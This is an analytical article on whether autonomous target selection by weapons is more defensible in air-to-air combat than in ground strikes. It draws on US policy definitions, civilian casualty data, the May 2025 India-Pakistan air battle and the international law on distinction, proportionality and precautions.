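# Whether autonomous engagement is more defensible in air-to-air combat than against ground targets

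## The argument and the terms it uses

An autonomous engagement is an attack in which a machine, once a person has activated it, selects the specific target and applies force without anyone choosing that target. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Some military writing raises the narrower question of whether the setting matters. One view is that a machine's choice of target is easier to defend in the air. In air combat beyond visual range, pilots rely on sensors to find and identify targets they cannot see. Few civilians are nearby and the targets are warplanes, whereas an attack on the ground may take place among houses, cars and people.

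The question matters in practice because the US Air Force is developing uncrewed wingmen, jet-powered combat drones that work with crewed fighters, and will arm them first with air-to-air missiles.

### From detection to impact

"Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence of steps that ends in an attack. The steps are the same for air and ground targets: detect an object, identify it, authorise an attack, launch a weapon, guide the weapon to the target and, if something looks wrong, cancel the attack.

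In long-range air combat, a fighter's radar first detects an object tens of kilometres away or farther, and its receivers pick up any radar or radio signals the object emits. On the American F-22 and F-35, the computer merges these readings into one track file and marks it hostile, friendly or unknown, according to *The Legal and Moral Problems of Autonomous Strike Aircraft*, by the defence journalist Majumdar (2014). This marking is called combat identification, and Majumdar writes that the pilot depends entirely on the computer for it. Someone must then authorise the shot under the rules of engagement, the orders on when, against what and on whose authority to use force. The missile flies toward the target's predicted position, usually with corrections from the launching aircraft. Many modern missiles finish the flight with an active seeker, a radar in the nose that finds and follows the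 target without outside help. Cancelling the attack after launch requires a working radio link and a missile that can accept the order.

Ground strikes can differ greatly depending on the target. When the target is a bunker or a factory, people identify it before launch. Majumdar gives the example of a destroyer crew that is ordered to attack a particular site and programs it into a Tomahawk cruise missile, which then finds its own way there. He argues that an uncrewed aircraft that bombed the same site would be doing nothing new.

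A ground attack is harder when the target appears unexpectedly, such as an S-400 surface-to-air missile battery that an aircraft encounters mid-sortie. Cameras, infrared sensors and ground-mapping radars then have to detect and identify the launcher in flight, separating it from clutter, the background objects and echoes that hide a target or resemble it. Near civilians, the pilot also has to choose a weapon that suits the surroundings, such as a 2,000-pound bomb, a 250-pound bomb or a burst of cannon fire, or decide not to attack. The time left to cancel an attack varies widely. Some bombs scatter small guided munitions over a column of vehicles, and these strike within seconds of release.

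### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

US policy on such weapons is based on the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which also covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The department issued the directive in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023. Deptula (2023), in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes the current definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". The definition includes systems that a person supervises and can override, provided they need no further input to attack.

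A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives this 2012 wording from the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The directive's 2023 edition keeps the category. Work explains that a person selects the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it.

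The words "specific groups" allow the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon to include weapons that select individual targets within a group. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small munitions called skeets, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to select and attack an armoured vehicle. No person chooses the individual vehicles, but the Pentagon classes the bomb as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. By the same reasoning, a pilot who assigned a wingman a formation of four enemy fighters, and left it to select which to shoot first, would be using a semi-autonomous weapon. Under the stricter definition at the head of this section, both cases are autonomous engagements.

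These definitions may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline was September 3, and it is unclear whether a new edition has come out. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the secretary how the department would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. Usage outside the directive is even looser. States have no agreed definition, and according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons.

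### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

How much a person controls an attack depends on when that person acts. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack until someone approves the target.

With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless someone vetoes it. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have such a mode for raids too large for operators to handle shot by shot. Crews can switch it off quickly, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

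A person can also limit the target classes, search area and search duration before launch, then take no further part. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which the United States developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers, would have flown up to 70 miles, searched 62 square miles and destroyed anything that matched its stored signatures. Tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially in wider or longer searches.

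An attack counts as autonomous engagement unless a person approves each target, as in the first arrangement. The directive does not require such approval. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and in his CNAS paper Work considers a deliberate decision to launch a lawful attack within set bounds sufficient. Some critics want a person to be able to stop the weapon at every step. Work replies that this would take 40 operators for one load of skeets, and that commanders denied such weapons might turn to unguided ones that do more damage. His reply is somewhat persuasive against second-by-second supervision, but less so against requiring a person to approve each target before launch, which a pilot firing one missile at one aircraft can do.

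### The case for the air

The argument for the air has five premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

*Few civilians are present.* Work makes this point about the sea. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo at a hostile one with no person involved. He judges the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low, since there were no civilian objects under the sea, the mine ignored surface ships and friendly submarines knew where the minefields lay. Majumdar writes that there are few civilians at sea and little chance of meeting any around an air defence site deep behind enemy lines. Neither makes the claim about the sky. Extending it there is natural but imperfect, because airliners use the sky every day and nothing comparable moves through the deep ocean. American practice does suggest that planners have considered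 where a weapon would be used. The Navy fielded CAPTOR and, in the early 1980s, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk that searched for its own target, while the missile meant to search on land was not fielded.

*The targets are military by design.* A fighter or bomber has no civilian use, so little is left to decide once someone has identified its type and side. A military objective is an object that an attacker may lawfully strike because of its nature, location, purpose or use, and a lorry or a block of flats may be one on one day and not on the next. Majumdar relies on this idea when he recommends starting with "obviously" military targets, such as surface-to-air missile sites and columns of tanks on an open battlefield.

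*The background is uncluttered.* Here Majumdar compares the two settings directly. He writes that the computer already identifies targets for the pilot in long-range air combat, so letting it fire as well would be a very small technological step. Attacking the ground is "somewhat more challenging" because sensors and navigation systems misplace targets, the environment interferes and enemies use camouflage. But he adds that a good enough combination of cameras and radars can identify ground targets too. This comparison is about technical feasibility. He discusses law and ethics separately and does not rank air above ground there.

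*Decisions come too fast for people.* Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who commanded the no-fly-zone operation over northern Iraq in 1998 and 1999, writes of autonomous weapons generally that they can shorten every stage of the kill chain, and that the side that completes it faster can end the war sooner, with fewer deaths on both sides. Speed gives an air force a reason to want these weapons, but it makes their use more defensible only if people deciding in a hurry would make more mistakes, or if more people would die in a defeat. Deptula also praises uncrewed aircraft for nearly the opposite reason, that they can stay overhead longer, which allows as much time as needed to be sure of a target.

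*Missiles already guide themselves.* Deptula points out that thousands of air-to-air missiles home in on their targets without help, among them the American AIM-120, the Russian AA-12 and the Chinese PL-12 and PL-15. Work dates the combat debut of the heat-seeking AIM-9 to 1958. Deptula's next example is the Javelin anti-tank missile, so the precedent also covers ground targets. It needs care as an argument for autonomous engagement, because the pilot still chooses the aircraft that the missile follows. Majumdar's point about the F-22 and F-35 bears more directly on that choice. If the pilot has only the computer's label to go on, the pilot's approval may add little. How much it adds depends on what else the pilot knows, such as that a friendly flight is late coming home.

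None of these three writers makes the whole argument. Majumdar supplies the technical comparison, but he would begin autonomous attacks with fixed sites, air defence batteries, tank columns and ships, and does not list air combat. He would keep autonomous weapons out of counter-insurgency and, for a time, out of strikes close to friendly troops. Deptula asserts that missiles guide themselves, that autonomy is faster and that it reduces misidentification, but he does not compare air with ground. Work comes nearest to favouring the air, because he names air defence and air combat as fields in which artificial intelligence could improve target discrimination. However, his example is software that helps an overloaded crew make sense of its data, rather than software that fires without them.

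### The case against

The opposing argument begins with the difficulty of identifying a target beyond visual range, where nobody can see it. The computer infers what the target is from echoes, emissions, movement and the lack of a friendly reply. Identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio question and reply, can confirm a friend but cannot by itself prove that an aircraft is an enemy. An empty background therefore helps with detection more than with identification, and the crew may have a clear radar echo without knowing whose aircraft it is.

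A mistake in the air can also kill many people. When the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, all 290 people aboard died. CNAS attributes the error to the mental overload of the ship's commanders, who faced aircraft and gunboats at once near a commercial air route, and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. A critic can accept that explanation and still conclude that it is dangerous to let a machine fire on its own in the air, because the information reaching the ship could be fatally misread.

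Some ground targets are easier to locate and identify than many aircraft. A bunker stays at its coordinates, and a radar station that is transmitting reveals its position and often its type. The United States designed the Tacit Rainbow missile, which it cancelled in 1991, to circle over a chosen area until it detected a hostile radar and then dive on it. By contrast, an aircraft that sends no signals and answers no calls might be a bomber, a damaged friendly aircraft or a civil flight with a failed transponder. If that comparison holds, whether autonomous engagement is defensible depends on how surely the attacker can identify the target and who is near it, rather than on whether the target is in the air or on the ground.

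*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, held that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the legal rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity, and called for a treaty to ban them everywhere. The legal scholar Benjamin Wittes answered that machines can distinguish military targets better than people can in some situations. According to Work, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and human operators made most of those errors. This partly supports Wittes because it is good evidence that people misidentify targets on the ground. However, it does not show that a machine would have done better, and it does not bear on air combat.

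### Three meanings of "more defensible"

"More defensible" may mean more likely to be lawful, less harmful or easier to justify morally, and the answer can depend on the meaning. If a machine shoots only at enemy fighters over an empty ocean, the attack may well be lawful and no civilian dies. But someone who believes that no machine should decide to kill a person will object to it as strongly as to an attack on a barracks, because the pilot is a person too. Deptula himself calls moral concern about delegating such decisions legitimate.

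The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Majumdar cites, argue that a weapon is not unlawfully indiscriminate merely because it selects its own target. If they are right, this applies to both air-to-air combat and attacks on ground targets, so any legal advantage for air-to-air combat has to come from the facts of particular attacks.

One part of the harm is the expected number of deaths from mistakes, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the number of people it kills. If mistakes become ten times rarer but each kills ten times as many people, the expected toll stays the same. Mistakes are less likely in air-to-air combat because the sky is emptier than the ground, but one that brings down a full airliner kills more people.

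The argument is also ambiguous about what the machine is being compared with. Deptula and Work mostly compare it with a human operator. A machine might outperform people in both settings, or do worse than people in both and still make fewer mistakes in the air than on the ground. Proof that automation reduces error would support using it but would not show where to use it first.

### The first American wingmen

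The US Air Force's programme seems at first to support the argument. It has been testing two prototypes, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, with competing mission software from Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, and in February 2026 it planned to pick the winners by the end of the year. FlightGlobal (2026) reports that the software will initially handle only air-to-air weapons and communication with crewed aircraft, including taking tasks from their pilots and sending back sensor data. Later generations should do more.

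The report gives no reason for the limit, so it does not show whether the air force judged air combat ethically safer or just a more manageable first job for new software. The published case for building the aircraft is practical. FlightGlobal cites the high cost and slow production of crewed fighters, and Deptula cites the shrinking American combat fleet. The expected widening of the role fits a development schedule better than a settled moral line between air and ground, though a cautious air force that saw a moral difference might also start with air combat and expand from there. The limit also does not show how much autonomy the wingmen will have, because an aircraft that carries only air-to-air missiles may still need a pilot to approve every shot.

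## Civilians in the air and on the ground

Most of the sky is empty most of the time, and nearly all the civilians at the heights where fighters meet are inside airliners. The relevant number for judging an attack, though, is how many civilians are within the weapon's reach when something goes wrong. On the ground, civilians also die when nothing goes wrong, because they live or work beside a correctly identified target. No civilians live or work beside a fighter at 30,000 feet, which is probably the strongest reason to consider autonomous engagement more defensible in the air.

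### Civilian deaths from strikes on the ground

The broadest recent count comes from the Explosive Weapons Monitor, a research project of a coalition that campaigns against bombing in populated areas. It recorded at least 22,616 civilians killed in 65 countries, territories and maritime locations in 2025, according to NationofChange's *Israel linked to majority of global civilian deaths from explosive weapons* (2026). Humanity & Inclusion, a charity in the coalition, puts the 2024 figure at 28,600 and attributes the fall almost entirely to ceasefires in Gaza and Lebanon. The Monitor attributes more than half of the 2025 deaths to Israeli forces, so one military's campaigns strongly affect any worldwide average.

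These deaths came from shells, rockets and planted bombs as well as from aircraft. The Explosive Weapons Monitor's *EWIPA Monitor 2025 Key Messages* reports that air-launched weapons featured in about 67 per cent of the incidents that affected civilians or civilian infrastructure. Applying that share to the deaths gives roughly 15,000, but this assumes that an air strike kills as many people as a shell does, and some of the incidents may have damaged only buildings. The true share of deaths could be higher, since the head of Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), a British charity, said in remarks on ReliefWeb that air strikes are among the most lethal explosive weapons.

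AOAV keeps a separate count. Its staff read English-language news reports every day and log the place, the weapon, the reported user and target, and the number of people killed and hurt, according to Crisis Response Journal's *The human cost of explosive weapons*. For 2025 they recorded 17,589 civilians killed and 27,769 wounded, according to Ara's *Fewer attacks but more deaths*. This method misses casualties that English-language media don't report, and there may be many of these in Sudan or Myanmar. The Monitor's total is higher, probably because it uses a wider range of sources. *Explosive Weapons Monitor 2024* (Young, 2025) credits AOAV, the Syrian rescue organisation the White Helmets, and several other groups. The two counts overlap, so adding them together would count some casualties twice.

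Of the civilians AOAV counted as killed or injured in 2025, 97 per cent were in populated areas, according to a summary reposted by Little Bunker (2026). This figure does not give the risk per strike, because nobody has matched it with the number of strikes in each kind of place, and "populated" covers everything from a market town to the middle of Gaza City.

The number of civilians a strike endangers should depend heavily on population density. A weapon that endangers everyone within 56 metres covers about a hundredth of a square kilometre. In a district with 10,000 people per square kilometre, that area would contain 100 people on average. In open country with 10 people per square kilometre, ten such strikes would endanger one person on average. Walls, cellars and the time of day alter these numbers, but hardly by the factor of a thousand that separates the two places.

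Neither count separates mistakes from other deaths. Both include civilians killed beside a correctly identified target and civilians attacked on purpose. They show how much harm explosive weapons do among people, but not how often an attacker, human or machine, picks the wrong target.

### How the sky empties

Civil air traffic leaves a combat area when a state closes or restricts its airspace, or when airlines choose to fly around a region that is still open. States close or restrict airspace by issuing a NOTAM, a notice to pilots and airlines. IATA, the airlines' trade association, describes these notices as a basic layer of protection when a conflict breaks out.

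Closing airspace keeps civilians out of the fighting more effectively than evacuating a town does, because every airliner has to land within hours anyway. Residents of a town under attack may be too old or too poor to leave, or may have nowhere to go.

Clearing civilian aircraft from airspace takes time. Pakistan's ban on Indian aircraft on 24 April 2025 was orderly and involved no shooting, but two Indian airliners were already inside its airspace, and controllers let them continue, according to Flightradar24's *Pakistan closes its airspace to Indian aircraft*. A third was over Iran, approaching the border, and turned away to the south.

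Closures can also be short and frequent. Russian airports suspended operations 114 times between 28 June and 28 July 2026 because of Ukrainian drones, usually for a few hours, according to The Insider's *The war Russia started is closing its own sky*. Traffic returns after each raid and must clear again before the next. Most Western airlines left Russian airspace in 2022, but Chinese, Turkish and Gulf carriers still use it, according to Standart's *Зеленски обяви блокада на руското въздушно пространство*. Some fighting leads to no closure. During the strikes between Pakistan and Afghanistan in February 2026, neither state issued new restrictions, and airliners kept crossing the Kabul region, according to Safe Airspace, a database of risks to civil flights.

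So the premise is strongest in a long, declared war in which a government has closed the airspace and kept it closed. It is weakest in the first hours of a conflict and in short clashes that neither side calls a war.

### Airliners near the fighting of May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the best recent example because it combined long-range air combat with busy airline routes. After gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, India struck nine places in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir between 1:05 and 1:30 a.m. Indian time on 7 May, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Dawn's *PAF DGPR provides reconstruction of events* reports a Pakistani air force spokesman's claim that up to 70 Indian and 40 Pakistani fighters took part. The Wire's *Pakistan had tactical victory on first night of Op Sindoor* summarises a Swiss study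 which found that Pakistani missiles reached about 200 kilometres.

All times here are Indian, as the two countries' clocks differ by half an hour. India closed part of its airspace near the border from 9 p.m. on 6 May, four hours before its strikes, and gave "air exercises" as the reason, according to ch-aviation's *India, Pakistan close parts of airspace as conflict rages*. Pakistan's closure took effect at midnight, about an hour before the strikes. ch-aviation does not say when Pakistan issued the notice, which is what matters to a crew already in the air. The Pakistani spokesman said his side detected the Indian build-up at 12:40 a.m., 25 minutes before the strikes. An airliner cruising at 850 kilometres an hour covers about 350 kilometres in that time, so a crew could get well away if controllers knew at once where the fighting would be.

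India knew when the attack would come, so it could clear civilian aircraft from its own airspace early, but clearing Pakistan's airspace would have given the attack away. Any attacker who wants surprise has this problem, so civilian traffic on the defender's side will probably be heaviest when the first missiles are fired.

Pakistan's army said that 57 flights carrying thousands of passengers were in the air during the strikes. Dawn quotes the army's spokesman as counting domestic flights among the 57, whereas The Daily Star's *India-Pakistan Conflict* reports 57 international flights. The number is plausible for a country that lies under the routes between Europe and South-East Asia, but Pakistan is the only source for it. India's aviation ministry did not immediately answer a request for comment.

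A Pakistani newspaper went further and accused India of hiding behind airliners. The Express Tribune's *Did India use commercial flights as 'human shields'?* compares airline tracks with a Pakistani air force chart of Indian fighter positions. It places a Qatar Airways flight and a China Southern flight near Bathinda, in Indian Punjab, close to where Pakistan says a Rafale was flying. Anyone can check the airliners' positions against public tracking data, but the fighters' positions come from one of the combatants. Even if the fighters' positions are right, airliners on ordinary routes over India are weak evidence that India put them there as cover.

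India accused Pakistan of the same thing. At a briefing on 9 May, its officers said that Pakistan had launched drones and missiles at 8:30 in the evening without closing its airspace, and was using airliners "as a shield". As an example, they cited a flynas Airbus A320 that left Dammam at 5:50 p.m. and landed at Lahore at 9:10 (Consulate General of India, Hong Kong, *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR (May 09, 2025)*, 2025). By those times, the airliner took off well before the alleged attack and landed 40 minutes after it began.

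The factual part of the Indian complaint is fairly well supported. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people who run international flights, wrote on 7 May that Pakistan had shut several northern airways but not its whole airspace, and that its airports had reopened. Business Today's *Shields in the sky* (2025) counts 104 flights at Islamabad, Lahore and Karachi over 28 hours, 39 of them by foreign carriers. Lahore is 17 kilometres from the border. As with the Pakistani accusation, the evidence does not establish a motive. According to DW, Pakistan denied carrying out the overnight attacks. A government that wanted to look calm, or to keep earning money from its airports, would also have left them open.

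Many airlines avoided Pakistan's airspace without waiting for either government to act. Lufthansa had been doing so for days before the strikes. By 3:35 a.m. on 7 May, about two hours after the last Indian strike, tracking data showed Pakistan's skies "virtually empty", according to Business Today's *Operation Sindoor impact* (2025). The airlines' own caution therefore cleared much of the airspace, but mostly after the first and largest air battle.

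Neither side hit an airliner. On the ground, Pakistan's military reported 31 people killed and 57 injured within hours, according to Dawn's *Pakistan downs 5 Indian jets as retaliation for late-night strikes* (2025). India disputes who they were, and some may have died from shelling rather than air strikes. The difference between air and ground that night was large and is consistent with the argument that autonomous engagement is more defensible in the air, but one night is too little evidence to establish how dangerous air combat is to airliners.

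### Wreckage and missed missiles

Air combat also endangers people on the ground. Destroyed aircraft fall, often with fuel and weapons aboard, and so do missiles that miss. The Swiss study confirmed from images that India lost at least three aircraft on the first night, and intact BrahMos cruise missiles, heavy weapons designed to wreck buildings, turned up on the ground. If one had exploded in a village, the victims would have been casualties of air combat, though it would be hard to record them as such in most databases.

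The Indian fighters were over Indian territory when the missiles reached them, so the wreckage endangered Indian civilians. A state that shoots down an intruder over its own territory puts its own civilians at risk. In October 2026, air defences near Khartoum intercepted a group of drones, and one crashed in a residential area, according to Safe Airspace's *World Airspace Risk Summary* (2026).

Closing the airspace does not protect people on the ground from falling wreckage. The danger to them depends on population density, as it does in a ground strike, although wreckage without a live warhead endangers a smaller area than a bomb does. The danger is close to zero over the open sea, but not over the plains of Punjab. Nobody appears to publish a rate of civilian casualties per aircraft shot down.

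### How often and how many

The worked example below compares rare errors that kill many people with frequent errors that kill few. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of any real weapon.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 air engagements hits an airliner and kills all 150 people aboard. The expected toll is 150 divided by 1,000, or 0.15 deaths per engagement. If 5 per cent of ground strikes hit the wrong target and each error kills 3 civilians, the expected toll is 0.05 times 3, or 0.15 deaths per strike. The expected tolls are equal because the ground weapon errs 50 times as often, but each error in the air kills 50 times as many people.

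If closing the airspace removes 95 per cent of the airliners, and the chance of hitting one falls in proportion, the expected toll in the air drops to 0.0075 deaths per engagement. The ground figure also drops to 0.0075 if the attacker picks a target with so few people living nearby that fatal errors become 20 times rarer.

| Illustrative case | Chance of a fatal error | Deaths per error | Expected deaths per attack |
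|---|---|---|---|
| Air, normal airline traffic | 0.1% | 150 | 0.15 |
| Air, 95% of airliners gone | 0.005% | 150 | 0.0075 |
| Ground, civilians nearby | 5% | 3 | 0.15 |
| Ground, remote target | 0.25% | 3 | 0.0075 |

Most airliner deaths can occur before an airspace closure takes effect, even if few engagements happen that early. If a tenth of all engagements happen while traffic is still normal and the rest after the closure, the average is about 0.022 deaths per engagement, and roughly two-thirds of those deaths come from the early tenth. If wreckage also killed one person on the ground in every 100 engagements, that would add 0.01 to the average, more than airliners contribute per engagement once the sky is nearly clear.

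Equal averages can also produce very different records. In 100 ground strikes at these rates, the attacker would almost certainly make several fatal errors and would have a chance to notice and correct the fault. In 100 air engagements, the chance of hitting an airliner would be only about 10 per cent. But 100 engagements without such a hit would be poor evidence of safety, because at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence they would rule out only error rates above about 3 per cent. Ruling out rates above 0.1 per cent would take some 3,000 engagements without a hit. No airliner was lost in May 2025, which is reassuring but compatible with a risk that no airline would accept.

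The ground example leaves out civilians killed near correctly identified targets. The published counts include these deaths, which may well outnumber the deaths from errors. Adding them would strengthen the case that autonomous engagement is more defensible in the air, unless the attacker struck only isolated targets.

The real rates are mostly unknown. No force has a public record of autonomous air engagements long enough to yield an error rate, and nobody knows how many airliners are within missile range in a typical air battle. For ground strikes, there are no figures for how many harmed nobody or what share of civilian deaths came from choosing the wrong target. AOAV's 2025 data average a little over two civilians killed per recorded incident, so 3 per error is a reasonable order of magnitude, but no similar data support the 5 per cent or the one in 1,000.

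### Errors that start or widen a conflict

A mistaken attack can do harm beyond the deaths it causes if the other side thinks it was deliberate. This risk may be greater in the air, because armed aircraft from rival states meet in peacetime. Air forces routinely send fighters to inspect unidentified aircraft near their borders, and nearly all of these interceptions end without a shot. An aircraft that can fire autonomously could turn an inspection into an attack. Strikes on ground targets in another country seldom begin as inspections, because a government has usually decided to use force before the aircraft takes off. The nearest equivalents on land are border guns and sentry posts, which would carry a similar risk if they were autonomous.

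Longer missile ranges increase the number of such encounters. The Royal Australian Air Force's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War* says borders are becoming possible engagement zones perhaps 150 kilometres deep or more. Fighters can now threaten each other without leaving their own airspace, and airliners fly through the same zones.

Geo News' *'Kill them'* reports that, by Pakistan's account, the head of its air force authorised full engagement on 7 May only after an Indian projectile had entered Pakistani airspace. The account flatters him and is hard to check, but it describes the kind of decision that matters most in a crisis. Programmers could write a rule that forbids firing until a projectile crosses the border. It would be harder to write a rule for distinguishing a warning from an accident, or for judging whether the other government was looking for a way to de-escalate.

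Sources disagree about how readily an air battle escalates. *Airpower Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), which draws on experience in Pakistani air defence, calls the May fighting the most intense air combat ever between nuclear-armed states and judges existing doctrine for limited war fundamentally inadequate for it. An article for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) on the lessons for India's military concludes that air power, "once considered escalatory, has been normalized". Events give the second view some support, because both air forces fired on purpose, India lost several aircraft and a ceasefire still came within four days. But each government knew what it had ordered. After an autonomous error, one government would insist that it had not meant to fire, and the other would have to decide whether to believe it.

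Two incidents between the United States and China allow a rough comparison of errors in the air and against ground targets. During the 1999 Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had identified the wrong building, killing three Chinese citizens. In 2001, in peacetime, a Chinese fighter accidentally collided with an American surveillance aircraft it was intercepting near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. Both incidents caused serious diplomatic crises but neither led to fighting, so they give no reason to think that errors in the air are inherently more inflammatory. The stronger reason to worry about errors in the air is that there are more occasions for them before a war has begun.

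### Zones in which anything flying may be attacked

One way to limit the risk to civilians is to let machines fire freely only inside a marked block of airspace. Baykar, the Turkish maker of the Kizilelma uncrewed wingman, says the aircraft will eventually patrol and intercept autonomously in designated airspace. The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* (2026) suggests this may mean free-fire zones, where anything in the air is an allowable target, though Baykar may only mean an area to patrol. The Kizilelma shot down a jet-powered target drone in November 2025, but probably with a person's permission, so autonomous interception in designated airspace is still a plan.

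A zone of this kind removes the hardest step in the kill chain, which is identifying the aircraft. The machine only has to work out where the aircraft is, and a navigation computer can do that reliably. The CAPTOR mine took a similar approach, relying partly on friendly submarines knowing where the minefields were. Safety then depends on the boundary and on everyone knowing where it is, rather than on the machine's sensors.

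That knowledge can be wrong or incomplete for ordinary reasons. According to Safe Airspace, news outlets reported a 48-hour closure of Pakistan's airspace on the night of 7 May that the official notices did not clearly show. Pakistan cancelled some of its notices within hours. OPSGROUP found that the American aviation authority's website, which some crews check, omitted many of the Pakistani restrictions, so a pilot could have checked it in good faith and missed them.

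Crews may also enter a zone unknowingly because of false satellite-navigation signals, which pilots have reported around Lahore since December 2023. An airliner with an engine failure or a fire will head for the nearest runway regardless of any notices, and a medical or relief flight may hold a clearance that never reached the people running the zone. A damaged friendly fighter could return by the wrong route with its radio dead. An airliner at cruising speed would cross a zone 150 kilometres deep in about eleven minutes, which leaves little time to resolve any of these cases.

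The risk to civilians therefore depends heavily on where the zone lies. If it were far out over an ocean, with airlines rerouted for weeks and a wide empty margin around it, hardly anyone could stray in and wreckage would fall into the sea. A zone along the India-Pakistan border would need a margin wider than the range of its missiles, and with a 200-kilometre missile that margin would include Lahore, Amritsar and their airports. An army can set up a similar zone on land by fencing and clearing a strip of ground. The people who stray into it are usually farmers and refugees on foot. This happens more often than an airliner straying into an air zone, but each incident involves far fewer people.

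## Which targets the law allows in each setting

Free-fire zones are probably unlawful in the air as well as on the ground. The *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare*, which experts completed in 2009 for a Harvard University research programme, prohibits zones for unrestricted air attack. An air force may declare an exclusion zone and warn civil aircraft to stay out, but an airliner that strays in keeps its protection. An autonomous wingman could therefore fire at everything in a zone only if its operators had good grounds to believe that nothing but enemy military aircraft would be there.

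The manual restates existing law as its drafters understood it. It is not a treaty and does not bind states. It is useful here because the states that negotiated the main treaty were thinking mostly of civilians on the ground.

### The treaty rules and whom they bind

Additional Protocol I, which states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, sets out the principle of distinction in Article 48. Armed forces must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, such as those with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

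Article 51 also contains the rule of proportionality, which makes an attack unlawful if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

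The precautions in Article 57 require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military. Nathan Wood, who researches military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, stresses in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that none of these requirements forbids an attack that the attacker knows will kill civilians.

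More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia and China. The United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and Turkey have not, so it does not bind either side in the May 2025 air battle or the two countries whose wingmen appear above. They are still bound by customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states generally do. Davit Khachatryan's *Clarity and Consequence* (Lieber Institute, 2025) explains that the United States accepts the duty of precaution through custom and through the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*. The American reading of "military objective" is wider than most because it includes objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil whose sale pays for it. This adds many more targets on the ground than in the air.

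The protocol also treats air combat slightly differently. Article 49 limits most of these rules to attacks that may affect civilians or civilian objects on land. For other operations in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" rather than everything feasible, which is a little less demanding according to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary. The 2009 manual removes most of this difference by requiring attackers to take all feasible precautions to verify that an aircraft is a military objective, using evidence such as radar signature, radio replies, flight path and air traffic control records. If the treaty standard is looser in the air, an autonomous engagement there may be easier to defend in court, but the looser standard does not reduce the risk to airliners.

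### Military by nature or by use

An enemy fighter is a military objective by nature. The manual puts all other enemy military aircraft, including armed drones, in the same category, except medical aircraft and a few others. A fighter in flight also almost always passes the second step of the Article 52 test, though an old one in a museum does not.

Tanks, missile launchers and ammunition depots are military objectives by nature. But many ground targets are civilian objects that become lawful to attack for a time. A house becomes a military objective through its use when troops fire from it, and a school becomes one through its purpose when an army plans to turn it into a barracks. A mountain pass may qualify through its location. The house normally regains its protection when the troops leave. Its shape doesn't change, so an attacker has to learn its status from surveillance, intelligence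 or the fighting.

| Target | Usual legal basis for attack | What its type leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy fighter | Nature | Whether the crew is trying to surrender |
| Enemy military transport | Nature | Whether it is on a medical flight or carrying prisoners |
| Tank | Nature | Whether the crew has surrendered |
| Airliner | None, unless its use changes | Whether it is carrying troops |
| Bridge | Use or location | Whether the enemy army relies on it |
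| House | Use | Whether troops are inside now |

A military transport aircraft is a military objective by nature, but that does not settle every legal question about attacking it, because radar cannot detect who is aboard. When a Russian Il-76 crashed near Belgorod in January 2024, Russia said that Ukraine had shot it down with 65 Ukrainian prisoners of war aboard. Ukraine did not confirm that the prisoners were on it.

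An aircraft's type can also suggest the wrong status. In 2024 Ukraine packed A-22 light aircraft, a type that flying clubs use, with explosives and flew them without pilots at targets deep inside Russia. That use made the aircraft lawful targets. An autonomous weapon instructed to attack only recognised military types would have let them pass, and one with looser instructions might have attacked a flying club's aircraft.

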